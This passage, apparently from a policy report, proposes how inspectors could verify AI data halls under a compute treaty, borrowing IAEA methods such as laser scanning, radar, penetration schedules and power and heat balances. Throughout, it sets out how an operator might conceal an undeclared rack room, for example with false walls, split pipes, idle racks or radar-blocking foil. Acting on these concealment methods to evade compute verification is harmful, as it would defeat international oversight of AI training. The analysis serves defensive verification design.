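The last field is the essential equipment list. Since the IAEA's criteria favor custom-built equipment, a better test here might be whether 28 extra racks could run without the item. This test would include transformers, main switchboards, chillers, coolant distribution units and the larger network switches, but not light fittings or office computers. The entries would come from the operator's asset database, which records what equipment it owns and where. The list should also include the model and position of each accelerator rack. The serial numbers of individual chips can stay in the separate chip register that Scher and colleagues propose.

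### How accurate the records are

There seems to be little published research on how often such records are wrong in data centers, but the reasons for keeping them suggest a rough order of accuracy. The single-line diagram and the asset database are probably the most accurate, because an error in the first can kill an electrician and an error in the second can cost the company money at an audit. The cabling database is probably less accurate, because a technician who moves a cable to get a training run going again may forget to update it, with no consequence until someone needs to find that cable. The building information model could also be wrong if nobody has updated it since the contractors left.

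An inspectorate could measure the error rate by sampling. If inspectors traced 300 cables picked at random from the records and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records were wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even a 1 percent error rate would make one undeclared fiber hard to notice, though. The example hall has at least 10,800 cables if each accelerator has one link to a leaf switch, so an honest operator could have 108 wrong entries at that rate.

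For that reason, it would make sense to give operators a few months to survey their halls and correct their records before the declaration became binding. The IAEA offers no precedent for a grace period on a cabling database, but current information is similarly important for nuclear plants. Durst and colleagues call it essential because an operator can sometimes expand a plant's capacity at very short notice.

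### How much detail is enough

US rules for nuclear operators, which FindLaw reproduces, require design information detailed enough "to enable knowledgeable determinations", which leaves a lot to judgment. If a data hall's declaration gave only the total floor area to the nearest 1,000 square meters, rounding would hide the 84-square-meter room in the example. Ordinary repairs would make a declaration that listed the serial number of every part false within hours. At the failure rate Meta saw while training Llama 3, a cluster of 10,800 accelerators would have about five unexpected interruptions a day. Many would not require a new part, but each one that did would create a discrepancy.

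The right level is probably one at which any change too small to declare is also too small to support a forbidden cluster. The tolerances below follow that principle. They are original suggestions for the example hall, and neither the IAEA nor the AI literature sets such figures.

| Field | Suggested level of detail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Site and purpose | Every building, and the use of every room | A single misdescribed room could hold the racks |
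| Floor plans | Walls, floors and ceilings within 10 cm | A rack is several times deeper than this |
| Penetrations | Every opening in use, and every empty one over 2 cm wide | Fiber needs very little space |
| Single-line diagram | Exact rating of every circuit above 10 kW | An ordinary rack draws about 10 kW |
| Cooling schematic | Every unit or branch that can remove over 100 kW | One accelerator rack produces 130 kW |
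| Network topology | Exact ports for cables between racks or leaving the hall | One extra link can defeat a bandwidth limit |
| Essential equipment | Exact model, number and position | Replacing an item with an identical one needs only a log entry |

The 10 cm tolerance needs an extra rule. If 20 rooms in a row were each 10 cm shorter than drawn, the errors would total 2 meters, enough for a narrow room. The inside dimensions and wall thicknesses should therefore also add up to the building's outside length within 10 cm. Similarly, many circuits just below 10 kW could together supply a cluster, so the operator should declare the total capacity of the small circuits on each panel.

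Inspectors could measure more finely than this. According to Durst and colleagues, the software in the IAEA's laser scanner highlights changes of about 1 cm or less. At that setting, it would flag a cable tray pushed slightly to one side, and inspectors would spend their visit asking about such minor changes. They could set a coarser threshold for walls.

### Why operators would object

Some of the secrets in the declaration would be commercial. The plans would show how tightly a company packs its racks and how it cools and connects them, which a competitor could copy. This objection is stronger for a company that designs its own chips and builds its own racks around them than for one that uses standard equipment, since NVIDIA, Schneider Electric and Microsoft have published detailed descriptions of their own designs.

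Governments would worry more about sabotage and espionage, as Iran's complaints about the IAEA suggest. A single-line diagram identifies the few pieces of equipment whose loss would stop the whole hall, and a network topology shows where a spy could intercept the most traffic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. They treat it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that an inspector who visits a data hall does not also see a military base.

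Leaving some details out of the form would help a little. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, yet the enrichment form includes a question about physical protection. Inspectors looking for a hidden room don't need the guards' schedule or the alarm codes, so a data hall form could omit them.

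INFCIRC/153 also forbids the IAEA to share what it learns with any state, though specific information may go to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it. That protection requires an international body to do the inspecting. If the United States and China inspected each other directly, each would be handing its drawings to the government it feared.

### Where the drawings would stay

Under INFCIRC/153, a state can already ask IAEA inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises rather than take it away, provided that the information stays available for further checks. In the United States, the NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* requires an operator who wants this to identify the document and explain why it is sensitive. If the NRC agrees, it decides where the document will remain. The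 NRC can also withhold some information from examination altogether, where the safeguards agreements allow. A rival is unlikely to accept a similar exemption for data halls, because the withheld drawing might be one it needed to verify the layout.

Data halls could follow the Rokkasho arrangement and keep the drawings on site in a jointly sealed cabinet. This protects the drawings well while relations are good. But if the host expelled the inspectors, the inspectorate would lose its only copy and have little to compare the building with when it returned. Its headquarters should therefore keep at least a summary of the hall's outer dimensions, total power and number of racks.

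A cryptographic commitment could solve part of this problem. The operator runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the inspectorate. In practice nobody can recover the file from the string or find a different file that produces the same string. When inspectors later require the operator to open a file, they compute its string again. If the two strings match, the operator has not altered the file since the declaration. The inspectorate could keep the strings at headquarters while the drawings stayed in the sealed cabinet, so inspectors could detect a substitution even after a long absence.

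The operator would have to add a long random number to each file before computing its string. Otherwise, a spy could work out a short record, such as the two ports that a cable connects, by trying every possible pair. The operator could also combine the strings for thousands of cable records into a Merkle tree, which has a single string at the top. It could then reveal one of 10,800 records, along with 14 intermediate strings, while keeping the other records secret.

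Commitments prevent later changes, but the operator could commit to a false drawing. If two sheets in a set of 200 were false and inspectors opened 20 at random, they would have only a 19 percent chance of opening at least one false sheet, and would still have to notice that it differed from the building. They would do better to ask for the sheet that covers the room they are standing in. Closed files also prevent much of the desk review, since nobody can check whether the circuits add up to 19.5 MW without seeing all of them. A sensible arrangement would use challenge-only files for individual cable records and let inspectors read the complete floor plans and power diagrams on site.

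INFCIRC/153 also has a provision that might suit companies with proprietary hardware. At a state's request, the IAEA can draw a special accounting boundary around a process step that involves commercial secrets. A data hall could similarly have a closed area around a few rows of unusual racks. Inspectors would check its walls and every pipe, power cable and fiber that crossed them, but not the arrangement inside. The operator could still rearrange the racks in secret, but it could not power more of them than the declared power feeds allowed.

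Scans raise the same concerns as drawings, and software could limit what inspectors see of them. A computer on site would compare each new scan with the reference model, the verified record from earlier inspections, and display only the places that differed. An inspector might see that a wall had moved but not see the racks beside it. Both sides would have to trust the computer, which probably means keeping it under joint seal too. A false wall already standing at the first scan would become part of the reference model, and no later comparison would reveal it, however good the software, so someone has to see the whole hall at least on the first inspection.

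## Finding undeclared rooms and wall penetrations

To find a room missing from the floor plans, inspectors can measure a building inside and out and check that the dimensions add up. They can also account for every opening in its walls, floors and ceilings. Most of the IAEA's instruments for these checks would also work in a data hall, though this is an inference, since there seems to be no published trial in one.

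### Scanning the hall

A laser scanner like the one at Rokkasho stands on a tripod, sweeps an invisible beam around the room, and calculates the distance to each surface from the time the reflection takes to return. Within minutes it records many millions of points, which make up the three-dimensional model. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, a 2010 symposium paper by Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, explains how the IAEA uses these models and also covers radar and infrared cameras.

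In a data hall the racks would block the beam, so inspectors would have to carry the scanner into every aisle. Software then merges the scans by lining up the surfaces they share, which is much easier now than it was at Rokkasho. On June 9, Leica Geosystems (2026) announced a series of scanners that track their own movements and line up the scans as the crew walks around. According to Geo Week News' *Leica’s new RTC series merges two scanner lines into one scalable platform*, several people can scan a site at once and see which parts their colleagues have covered.

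On the first inspection, inspectors compare the merged model with the operator's computer model of the building. If there are only drawings, they measure distances in the scan and check them against the drawings one at a time. The result becomes the reference model. On a later visit they scan again, and the software calculates how far each surface has moved. It highlights any that moved more than a distance the inspector chooses, and can log the location. The new scan can be taken from different positions and with a different type of scanner, so an inspectorate could replace its equipment and keep its old reference models.

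Scanners have become faster since the IAEA began using them, with a longer range:

| | IAEA scanner, 2009 | Leica RTC series, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 50 to 80 m | 85, 130 or 270 m, depending on the model |
| Time for one scan | Usually under 5 minutes | About 1 min 40 s to 2 min 30 s |
| Accuracy | About 1 mm | 1.5 mm at 10 m, 3.8 mm at 50 m |
| Source | Durst and colleagues | Leica Geosystems |

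The newer accuracy figures are not necessarily worse, since they specify the distance. Leica Geosystems' *Leica RTC Series laser scanners* gives them for a very pale surface at 68 percent confidence, so about a third of measurements would have a larger error. Dark surfaces also reduce the range. The longest-range model reaches 270 m on a surface that reflects about a third of the light, but only 85 m on one that is nearly black, as many racks are. Even 85 m is enough for most views inside a hall 100 m long.

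Prices have fallen too. Durst and colleagues priced the IAEA's newer scanner at $150,000 to $200,000 in 2009. By 2024, Geo-matching's buyer's guide, *Terrestrial Laser Scanners*, listed prices from $15,000 to $120,000. In March 2026 the equipment dealer AllTerra Central listed a long-range scanner at $52,500 without software, or $1,612 a week to rent. Another dealer's page, KOREC's *Trimble X9*, listed a scanner from £28,500 plus a subscription. An inspectorate could now afford a scanner for every team, which the IAEA could not in 2009.

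Scanning the whole example hall would take less than a day. If inspectors needed 60 positions to see into every aisle, the faster Leica models would spend 100 minutes scanning and the 2009 scanner up to five hours, plus time to move the tripod. However, the operator might object that the faster models take panoramic photographs, can send their data to the cloud, and use video to merge scans automatically. If the operator insisted on covering the cameras, inspectors would probably have to merge the scans the old way.

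Inspectors also have to choose how large a difference the software should flag in the later comparisons. At 50 m, two scans of a wall that has not moved could easily disagree by 5 mm, because each has an error of about 4 mm. A threshold of 1 cm would therefore produce some false alarms. A threshold of 5 cm would produce very few, and the software would still flag any wall the operator had moved far enough to fit a rack behind it.

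*The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* (2010) describes what may be the closest nuclear parallel, a test at uranium stores in Pierrelatte, France. The operator moved containers rarely, but often enough to make sealing difficult. Scans showed which areas had changed since the last visit, so inspectors could concentrate on those. This worked both indoors and outdoors, and reduced the radiation dose to inspectors and staff. A data hall where the operator replaces a few racks between visits would be similar. But the operator at Pierrelatte was cooperating, and the reported benefits were in efficiency, so the test is not evidence that scanning defeats deliberate concealment.

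The scanner's beam stops at the first solid surface, so it does not reach under floor tiles, above ceiling panels, into closed ducts or behind false walls. A false wall looks like any other wall in a scan. If it was there before the first inspection, inspectors can find it only by noticing that the building is larger than its visible rooms account for.

### Adding up the dimensions

Suppose the example hall measures 100 m by 60 m on the outside, and a false wall near one end hides a room 3 m deep and 20 m long. At 3 square meters per rack, the room could hold 20 racks with 1,440 accelerators. Inspectors measure the outer footprint, then subtract the area of the walls and the floor area of every room they can enter. If the declaration is true, no area should remain.

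Ordinary measuring errors would not hide this room. If the inspectors' length and width measurements were each off by 1 cm, the area would be off by about 100 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.01 = 1.6 square meters. The concealed room takes up 60 square meters, nearly 40 times as much. A tape measure would be accurate enough, though a scan records the whole outline at once.

Walls are a bigger problem, because a scanner records only their faces. Suppose five walls cross the full 60 m width of the building, and the operator has declared each one 10 cm thicker than it is. The declared figures would still add up, but the building would have 50 cm × 60 m = 30 square meters of space that was not on the plans. Ten such walls would leave 60 square meters undeclared, as much as the concealed room.

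The space from ten walls would make a strip only 1 m deep, which is too shallow because a rack needs about 2 m, including room for a technician to work on it. Inspectors should compare lengths as well as areas, because along a straight line through a usable hidden room, the other rooms and the walls would add up to about 2 m less than the outside length.

One line is not enough, though, because the room in the example takes up only 20 m of the hall's 60 m width, and a line through the other 40 m would miss it. Inspectors would need lines a few meters apart in both directions, which they could draw on the merged scan without going back into the hall.

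Inspectors can also measure the thickness of most walls directly by scanning both sides and linking the scans through a doorway. Both faces then appear in the same model, where the distance between them can be measured. For outside walls, the scans need to continue through an exterior door. Each join between scans adds a little error, but ten joins with independent errors of 3 mm each would add only about 1 cm in total. Inspectors can also measure at a pipe or cable opening, where the edge of the wall is often visible.

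### Above, below and next door

The same check works vertically, but it should compare heights rather than volumes. A 10 cm error in the example hall's height would change its calculated volume by 600 cubic meters, while the 84-square-meter room for 28 racks would occupy only about 250 cubic meters at a height of 3 m. The floor-to-ceiling heights, floor slabs and spaces above the ceilings should add up to the height of the building. An undeclared level for racks would leave a gap of well over 2 m, far more than a 10 cm error.

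Inspectors would have to open the spaces above false ceilings and below raised floors. *UFC 4-133-01N*, a set of US military building criteria, warns that these spaces can be used for concealment and calls for at least one quick-release access panel, 18 inches (46 cm) square, per 400 square feet. At that rate, the example hall would need about 160 panels for each false ceiling or raised floor. The space under a raised floor is typically too shallow for a rack, but it could easily hold a pipe or cable leading to one.

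A basement is harder to find than a room above ground because its exterior is hidden. Inspectors can look for stairs, elevator shafts, ramps, drains and air vents that extend below the lowest declared floor. They can also ask for photographs of the excavation, although an operator hiding a basement is unlikely to have kept accurate ones. If inspectors did not observe the excavation, they would have to rely on these clues and on radar.

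The hidden room could also be in the building next door, in which case the hall's own dimensions would add up. Inspectors need to check each adjoining building in the same way and look for tunnels and pipes between the buildings. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed a laser scanner, mounted on a jeep or helicopter, that maps the outsides of buildings and their visible connections. It can also detect dips in the ground above buried pipes. The center demonstrated it around the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, but as of 2009 inspectors had made little use of it. Durst and colleagues recommended a $100,000 trial at a complete nuclear site.

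### Radar

Ground penetrating radar can reveal some of what a laser scan misses. An inspector moves an antenna across a floor or wall while it emits short radio pulses. Part of each pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties change, such as at a steel bar, a pipe or an air space, and the delay before the echo returns gives the depth. In one of the tests Jung and colleagues describe, the waves traveled through a concrete beam at about 12 cm per nanosecond. At that speed, an echo that returns after 5 nanoseconds comes from 30 cm deep, because the pulse has traveled 60 cm there and back.

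High frequencies give a sharper image but do not reach as far. The IAEA used 250 and 500 MHz antennas to examine the ground and 1,500 MHz for the beam. In concrete like that, the wavelength is 48 cm at 250 MHz and 8 cm at 1,500 MHz. As a rule of thumb, radar can separate two objects if their depths differ by about a quarter of a wavelength, which is 12 cm at 250 MHz and 2 cm at 1,500 MHz. A low frequency might therefore reveal a large space under a floor but not whether two pipes run through it.

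According to Jung and colleagues, radar reaches up to 15 m in dry sand, granite, limestone or concrete, but sometimes less than 1 m in moist soil or clay, which conduct electricity and absorb the waves. Its range through the floor of a data hall is likely to be far less than 15 m, because the steel bars in reinforced concrete reflect radar, and closely spaced bars can hide whatever lies behind them. Many upper floors are concrete on a continuous steel sheet, which blocks the signal completely.

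Moisture in concrete also slows the waves. If an inspector's estimate of their speed were off by 10 percent, a 30 cm wall would seem 3 cm thicker or thinner than it was. The inspector could still catch an operator who had overstated the wall's thickness by 10 cm.

An undeclared basement directly below the ground floor should be one of the easier targets, because a boundary between concrete and air gives a much stronger echo than one between concrete and soil. If a steel sheet blocked the signal, inspectors could ask why a floor that supposedly rests on the ground needs one. A basement buried under several meters of wet clay would be much harder to detect.

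The IAEA's early experience with radar was mixed. Durst and colleagues report that its equipment was heavy, needed a trained technician and produced flat images that were often difficult to interpret. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and their partners improved the software to produce three-dimensional images. At Hanford, a former US plutonium production site, the improved system was much better at picking out buried drums and vessels, but these were at shallow depth in desert soil, which suits radar. The workshop proposed a $500,000 test with pipes hidden in concrete walls and under 1 to 3 m of soil, and estimated that a system optimized for design information verification (DIV) would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

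An operator could also deliberately block radar with foil. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the construction rules for rooms where US agencies handle classified intelligence, recommends foil-backed wallboard or a similar layer in one type of wall to keep radio signals in. Foil-backed insulation is also common in ordinary buildings, so finding it would not prove that the operator meant to block radar. An agreement could let inspectors drill a small hole and insert a camera wherever the radar was blocked. Drilling would be cheaper than better radar and much more conclusive, but the operator would first have to mark any live cables.

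### Heat and noise instead of radiation

Nuclear inspectors can detect some hidden equipment because many nuclear materials emit gamma rays, which can pass through a pipe or a thin wall. This method would find nothing in a concealed computer room, because chips don't emit gamma rays. Two US national laboratories built a gamma camera for finding hidden equipment and combined it with a laser scanner. In a laboratory test, it located a concealed radioactive source 1 m long that stood in for a pipe. Durst and colleagues report that the combined system takes 30 minutes to several hours to make a measurement and costs about $500,000.

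The IAEA's portable X-ray device would not help much. It identifies metals and alloys, which can expose equipment made specially for nuclear use, but a data hall is full of ordinary copper and steel. Inspectors would have to look for the computers' heat, noise and power supply instead.

An infrared camera shows surface temperatures. The model that Jung and colleagues describe distinguishes differences of 0.1°C. They note that it can reveal warm pipes behind walls. The pipe warms the wall, and the camera detects the warm patch on its surface.

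Whether a thermal camera would reveal a hidden room depends on the wall. If the air in the room were 10°C warmer than the air in the hall, then with typical values for heat transfer, the hall side of a bare concrete wall 30 cm thick would be about 3°C warmer than the hall air, which the camera would easily detect. With 10 cm of insulation added, the difference would be only about 0.4°C. The camera could still detect that in a quiet building, but hot air from nearby racks could warm a wall by more. The operator could also remove the difference by cooling the hidden room to the temperature of the hall.

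Infrared is probably more useful from the outside. Late on a sunny afternoon, an infrared image can show the solid floors and walls behind a building's surface because they warm at a different rate from the parts between them. Jung and colleagues include an image that reveals slabs or walls this way. Inspectors could use one to count the building's levels and compare the count with the plans, although thick cladding would blur the image.

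Noise is easier to hide. Server fans, pumps and transformers in a concealed room would be loud, but so is the declared hall. The standard wall in *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* has three layers of wallboard with sound-absorbing material inside, and should be rated to reduce sound by roughly 45 decibels. If the concealed machines produced 85 decibels, about 40 would come through, and nobody would hear that over the racks in the hall. A transformer's low hum passes through walls more easily than speech does, so an inspector with a vibration sensor might detect it. The best time to listen would be when the hall was shut down for maintenance.

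An operator can insulate and soundproof a hidden room, but power cables and cooling pipes still have to enter it somewhere.

### Accounting for every opening

The operator would list every penetration in a penetration schedule, with its number, position, size and declared use. Inspectors would then use the schedule to examine each opening from both sides. They would match it to its declared use, confirm that it was sealed, or get an explanation from the operator that they could check. An opening for which they could do none of these would be a discrepancy. They would also look for unlisted openings, including behind cabinets and above the ceiling.

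Some invented entries for the example hall show how this could work:

| Opening | Declared use | What the inspector finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North wall, 60 × 20 cm | Power for rows 1 to 5 | Power conductors of the declared size | Matched |
| East wall, 10 cm sleeve | Spare | Filled and capped, with nothing inside | Inspector applies a seal |
| Floor, 5 cm hole | Not listed | Old data cables, cut at both ends | Explained, and operator removes them |
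| West wall, 21 cm pipe | Drain | Insulated pipe carrying cold water under pressure | Discrepancy |

The drain in the last row is suspicious because drains do not normally carry cold water under pressure. It is also the right size to cool a concealed room with 28 racks.

*ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* is the best published model for the rules on openings. Version 1.5.1, from 2021, was still in force in mid-2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), and the firm expects a revision. The rules are meant to keep out intruders and eavesdroppers, but many of them also make a wall easier to inspect.

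Builders must keep openings to a minimum. Electricity should enter the room at a single point, and telecommunications cables should share one opening where possible, with space to inspect them. Builders finish the wall around each duct, leaving no gap. They may install spare conduits for future use, but must fill and cap them. Where a large duct needs bars or grilles, it also needs an access port so an inspector can see them.

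Staff must also account for every communications cable from the point where it enters and label it with its exact use. They must remove unused wires or, if removal is not feasible, strip, bundle and ground them. They must disconnect, cap and label unused fibers. If a data hall followed these rules, an inspector who found an unlabeled cable would know something was wrong without tracing the cable to its other end.

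Some of the rules would need changing. A data hall that draws 19.5 MW could hardly bring all its power in at one point, but a new hall could have most of its openings in one or two walls. An existing hall would have to keep its openings where they are. The caps on spare conduits would also need tamper-evident seals, because an operator could remove an ordinary cap after the inspectors left and put it back before they returned. US agencies have less need for such seals because the people who run a secure room usually want its walls intact, whereas a data hall's operator may be trying to get around the rules.

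Checking every opening would be tedious but manageable. If the example hall had 500 openings and each took five minutes, one inspector would need about 42 hours. Fire regulations often require builders to seal the gaps around pipes and cables in fire-resistant walls, so many operators should already have some records to start from.

Splitting a supply between several openings would make it less obvious. Nine pipes with an inside diameter of 7 cm have the same total cross-section as one of 21 cm, and each would look like an ordinary branch pipe. Inspectors should therefore look for unusually large pipes and cables, and also add up the capacity of all those that go to each room.

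A hidden room might also have no connection with the hall. Its pipes and cables could come up through the floor or in through the outside wall, so inspectors who checked only the hall's inner walls would miss it. They should start with the building's outer shell, including the ground floor and roof, because any outside supply has to cross it.

The operator could avoid making an extra opening by tapping a declared supply. For example, a cold-water pipe could enter the building, branch behind a false wall and continue into the hall, and both openings would match the schedule. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* prohibits pipes and cables that serve other areas from crossing a secure room without special approval. A similar rule for data halls would keep supplies out of spaces they do not serve, and inspectors could require each main pipe and cable to remain visible along its whole route. Where that was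 impossible, they could measure the water flow or electric current at both ends of the hidden stretch and ask about any difference.

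## Checking the power system against its single-line diagram

A concealed room with 28 racks would draw about 3.6 MW, so inspectors who missed its false wall might still find it by tracing its power supply. They would compare the single-line diagram with the actual equipment, then check whether the declared equipment accounts for all the power entering the building. This procedure, too, is inferred from ordinary electrical practice.

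### From the grid to the rack

Suppose the example hall has two supply paths, A and B, and either can run all 150 accelerator racks alone. With invented but plausible ratings, the diagram would show this equipment on each path:

| Stage | Equipment on each path | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One 30 MVA transformer | Lowers the grid voltage to 11,000 volts |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Eight feeders for the racks, and others for cooling | Splits the supply and cuts off faults |
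| Hall transformers | Eight of 2.5 MVA | Lower 11,000 volts to 480 |
| Main switchboards | Eight that can carry 3,000 amperes each | Split the supply again |
| Backup supply | 20 MW of battery-backed supply, plus diesel generators | Covers outages |
| Distribution | 600 circuits, four to each rack | Carries power along the rows |

An MVA, or megavolt-ampere, is close to a megawatt for equipment like this. The step from 11,000 to 480 volts follows the conventional arrangement in Trane's *Reference Design #505*, a template from a cooling equipment maker. The eight circuits per rack, four from each path, come from Schneider Electric's *7,392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)*, a design for a single hall with 48 accelerator racks.

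In normal operation, each path carries half the load. The generators may be some distance from the hall they serve. In another Schneider Electric design, six diesel generators together serve four computer rooms, each through its own transformer. Inspectors therefore need the diagram for the whole site.

### Walking the diagram

Inspectors would start at their desks by adding up the ratings on the diagram. The combined rating of the circuits below each transformer should roughly match what the transformer can supply, and the total should match the operator's agreement with the electricity company. For xAI's Colossus, the local utility announced that it was supplying 142 MW through a new substation and 8 MW through an older one, and was building another to supply a further 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists estimated a similar figure for the unfinished substation from satellite images,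 which showed that it was about the same size as the 142 MW one.

On site, inspectors would follow the power from the grid connection inward. Each transformer has a nameplate with its rating, voltages and serial number. An operator could attach a false plate, so inspectors should send some of the serial numbers to the manufacturers and ask what they built. Large breakers need more care because many have an adjustable trip setting. A breaker built for 3,000 amperes may be set to open at 1,500, and an electrician can change the setting in minutes. The diagram should list both figures, and inspectors should judge the hall's capacity by the higher one.

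Next, inspectors would account for every breaker. Each should either feed the circuit shown on the diagram or be a spare with no cable attached. At two minutes each, checking the 1,200 rack circuits would take 40 hours. Inspectors should also count the cables leaving each switchboard, since someone could bypass the breakers by bolting a cable to the copper bars inside. An infrared camera would help, because a supposedly unused cable that is warm is probably carrying current.

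Live switchgear can kill, so the operator's electricians would have to open the covers while the inspectors watched. Schneider Electric's design duplicates the supply, so staff can shut down any part of the power system for maintenance while the racks keep running. Inspectors could look inside the equipment on path A while path B carried the load, then do the reverse.

A shutdown is also a good time to trace feeders. An electrician can send a signal down a dead cable and pick it up at the other end, which confirms where the cable goes even if most of it is inside a wall. When path A goes off, the current on path B should rise by the amount that path A was carrying. If it rises by less, something on path A had no second supply, and the inspectors should ask what it was.

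Inspectors should check the large equipment most closely. Supplying 3.6 MW at 480 volts takes about 4,400 amperes, nearly 50% more than one of the hall's switchboards can carry. An operator could split this load, for example by adding a 275-ampere circuit to each of the 16 switchboards, but inspectors would then have 16 chances to find one. Running a single cable from the 11,000-volt switchgear to a hidden transformer would be simpler. Inspectors should therefore trace every medium-voltage cable from end to end, even if they only sample the rack circuits.

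### Generators and batteries that are not drawn

An undeclared generator could supply the hidden room without connecting to the declared power system. Generators are hard to conceal because they need air, fuel and an exhaust. At typical efficiency, a diesel generator producing 3.6 MW would burn about 23,000 liters a day and need a tanker delivery roughly every day or two. A gas turbine with a buried pipeline would need no deliveries, so inspectors should ask the gas company for its records and check that every pipe has a declared use.

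Batteries matter less because they only store energy. The batteries in Schneider Electric's 7.4 MW design can supply 12 MW for five minutes, or 1 megawatt-hour. That would run the concealed room for about 16 minutes before the batteries needed recharging from another source. Batteries can still distort a brief measurement, as can the energy storage that NVIDIA has put inside its GB300 racks to smooth out rapid changes in power. Inspectors should therefore compare energy totals over several hours, when charging and discharging nearly cancel out.

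### The energy balance

Inspectors can use meters to measure how much power flows along the routes shown in the diagram. They would measure the supply from every grid line and generator, then subtract the power used by the declared racks, the cooling and other equipment, and the losses in transformers, batteries and cables. They would need an explanation for any power left over.

Checking the power system of a declared hall is much easier than finding a secret data center in a utility's records, because inspectors know roughly what the hall's total load should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities. They point out that a steady load of 10 MW could also be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital, while a load of 100 kW is similar to that of millions of mid-size commercial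 customers.

For a fuller balance, suppose the example hall also has 150 storage and network racks that use 14 kW each, as in Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI*, a template from a maker of power and cooling equipment. With the concealed room running, the inspectors might find:

| Item | Power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Metered supply | 28.2 |
| Declared accelerator racks | 19.5 |
| Storage and network racks | 2.1 |
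| Cooling | 2.0 |
| Losses | 1.0 |
| Remainder | 3.6 |

The operator might claim that the cooling was inefficient. In this example the building uses 1.31 times as much power as its declared racks. Schneider Electric expects a ratio of 1.12 for its design in San Francisco and 1.15 in Dallas, where the weather is hotter. A ratio of 1.31 would look suspicious in a new hall, but many older data centers have higher ratios. Inspectors should meter the cooling equipment rather than estimate its use from the climate, because even the small difference between San Francisco and Dallas would amount to about 650 kW here, enough for five accelerator racks.

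The smallest hidden load that the power balance could reveal depends on the accuracy of the meters. An uncertainty of 1 percent on the 19.5 MW that the accelerator racks draw is 195 kW, enough to hide one and a half racks, or 108 accelerators. At 5 percent, it is 975 kW, enough to hide seven and a half racks, or 540 accelerators. The balance would reveal the concealed room in either case. But a single hidden rack would break the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and the balance would probably miss it because its draw would equal only 0.67 percent of the declared load.

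The incoming supply can realistically be measured to within 1 percent. Electricity companies commonly bill large customers with meters designed to be accurate to 0.2 or 0.5 percent, although the current transformers that connect them to high-power cables add some error. The sensors built into computing equipment may be less accurate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found no published accuracy figure for the energy counter in NVIDIA's A100 chip, so they assumed 5 percent, a figure NVIDIA had given for power readings on much older chips.

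Metering each rack separately can reduce the error. If 150 rack meters had independent errors of 1 percent, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would typically be off by only 16 kW. If a shared calibration mistake made every meter read 1 percent high, the total would be off by the full 195 kW. An operator trying to hide a load would prefer a shared error, so the meters should not all come from one supplier that the operator chose.

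### Idle racks

The balance also fails if inspectors subtract the power the racks are supposed to draw instead of what they actually draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, compared with a maximum of 400 watts. There seems to be no comparable published figure for a full rack of newer chips, but if an idle rack used a quarter of its normal 130 kW, the operator could free about 3.7 MW by leaving 38 racks idle and claiming they were busy. That would be enough to run the 28 hidden racks without raising the building's total.

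An operator might accept that trade. The 38 idle racks would be under the inspectorate's monitoring and the 28 hidden ones would not.

Nameplate figures are unreliable even for busy racks. Facilities Dive reports that a Schneider Electric design for NVIDIA's GB300 racks allows up to 142 kW per rack. If inspectors used that maximum for racks that drew 130 kW, they would subtract 1.8 MW too much from the supply, which could conceal 13 racks.

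The remedy is to measure the racks and the supply at the same time. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching meters to the power distribution units that feed the servers. They note that a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, whereas precise measurements of individual chips may require changes to the servers. The best place for meters used in an energy balance is probably the panel at the end of each row. Schneider Electric's design already includes meters on each of these panels and on each branch circuit, so an inspectorate would know there was space for its own.

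### Why the ratings allow so much more

Adding up the ratings on the diagram would not reveal the hidden room, because even an honestly declared hall has far more electrical capacity than it uses. The example hall has 40 MVA of hall transformers for 19.5 MW of accelerator racks. Customers expect this duplication. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for its older H100 systems, for example, require the power strips in a rack to draw from separate distribution units, so that one failure does not stop the rack.

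Published designs show how large the margin can be:

| Design | Computing load | Installed equipment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | 6.9 MW | 14.4 MVA of distribution units | 2.1 |
| Schneider Electric | 7.4 MW | 12 MW of battery-backed supply | 1.6 |

Some hidden racks could run on this margin without reducing reliability. Schneider Electric's design has four 3 MW supply units and needs only three. Three can deliver 9 MW, which leaves 1.6 MW unused even if one unit fails. Scaled to the example hall, this margin would be 4.2 MW, more than the concealed room needs. The margin also has a legitimate use, because the racks briefly draw more than their normal maximum.

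In the example hall, which has two full power paths, the hidden racks would use part of the backup capacity. If path A failed, path B would have to carry 23.1 MW on equipment that can supply about 20 MW. The operator could avoid this overload by setting the hidden racks to switch off automatically whenever a path failed. Secret training would then stop a few times a year, which would be a minor nuisance.

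The diagram would limit capacity much more tightly in a hall without duplicated supplies, like Microsoft's near Atlanta. Requiring every operator to build this way would be unrealistic, because few places have reliable enough grid power. An agreement could instead limit a hall's total demand, measured at the grid connection. The operator could keep its spare transformers but would have to explain any demand above the limit.

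### Checking the heat

Because the electricity ends up as heat, inspectors can repeat the balance using the cooling water. The heat that the water carries away is its flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature:

heat (kW) = flow (kg/s) × 4.19 × temperature rise (°C)

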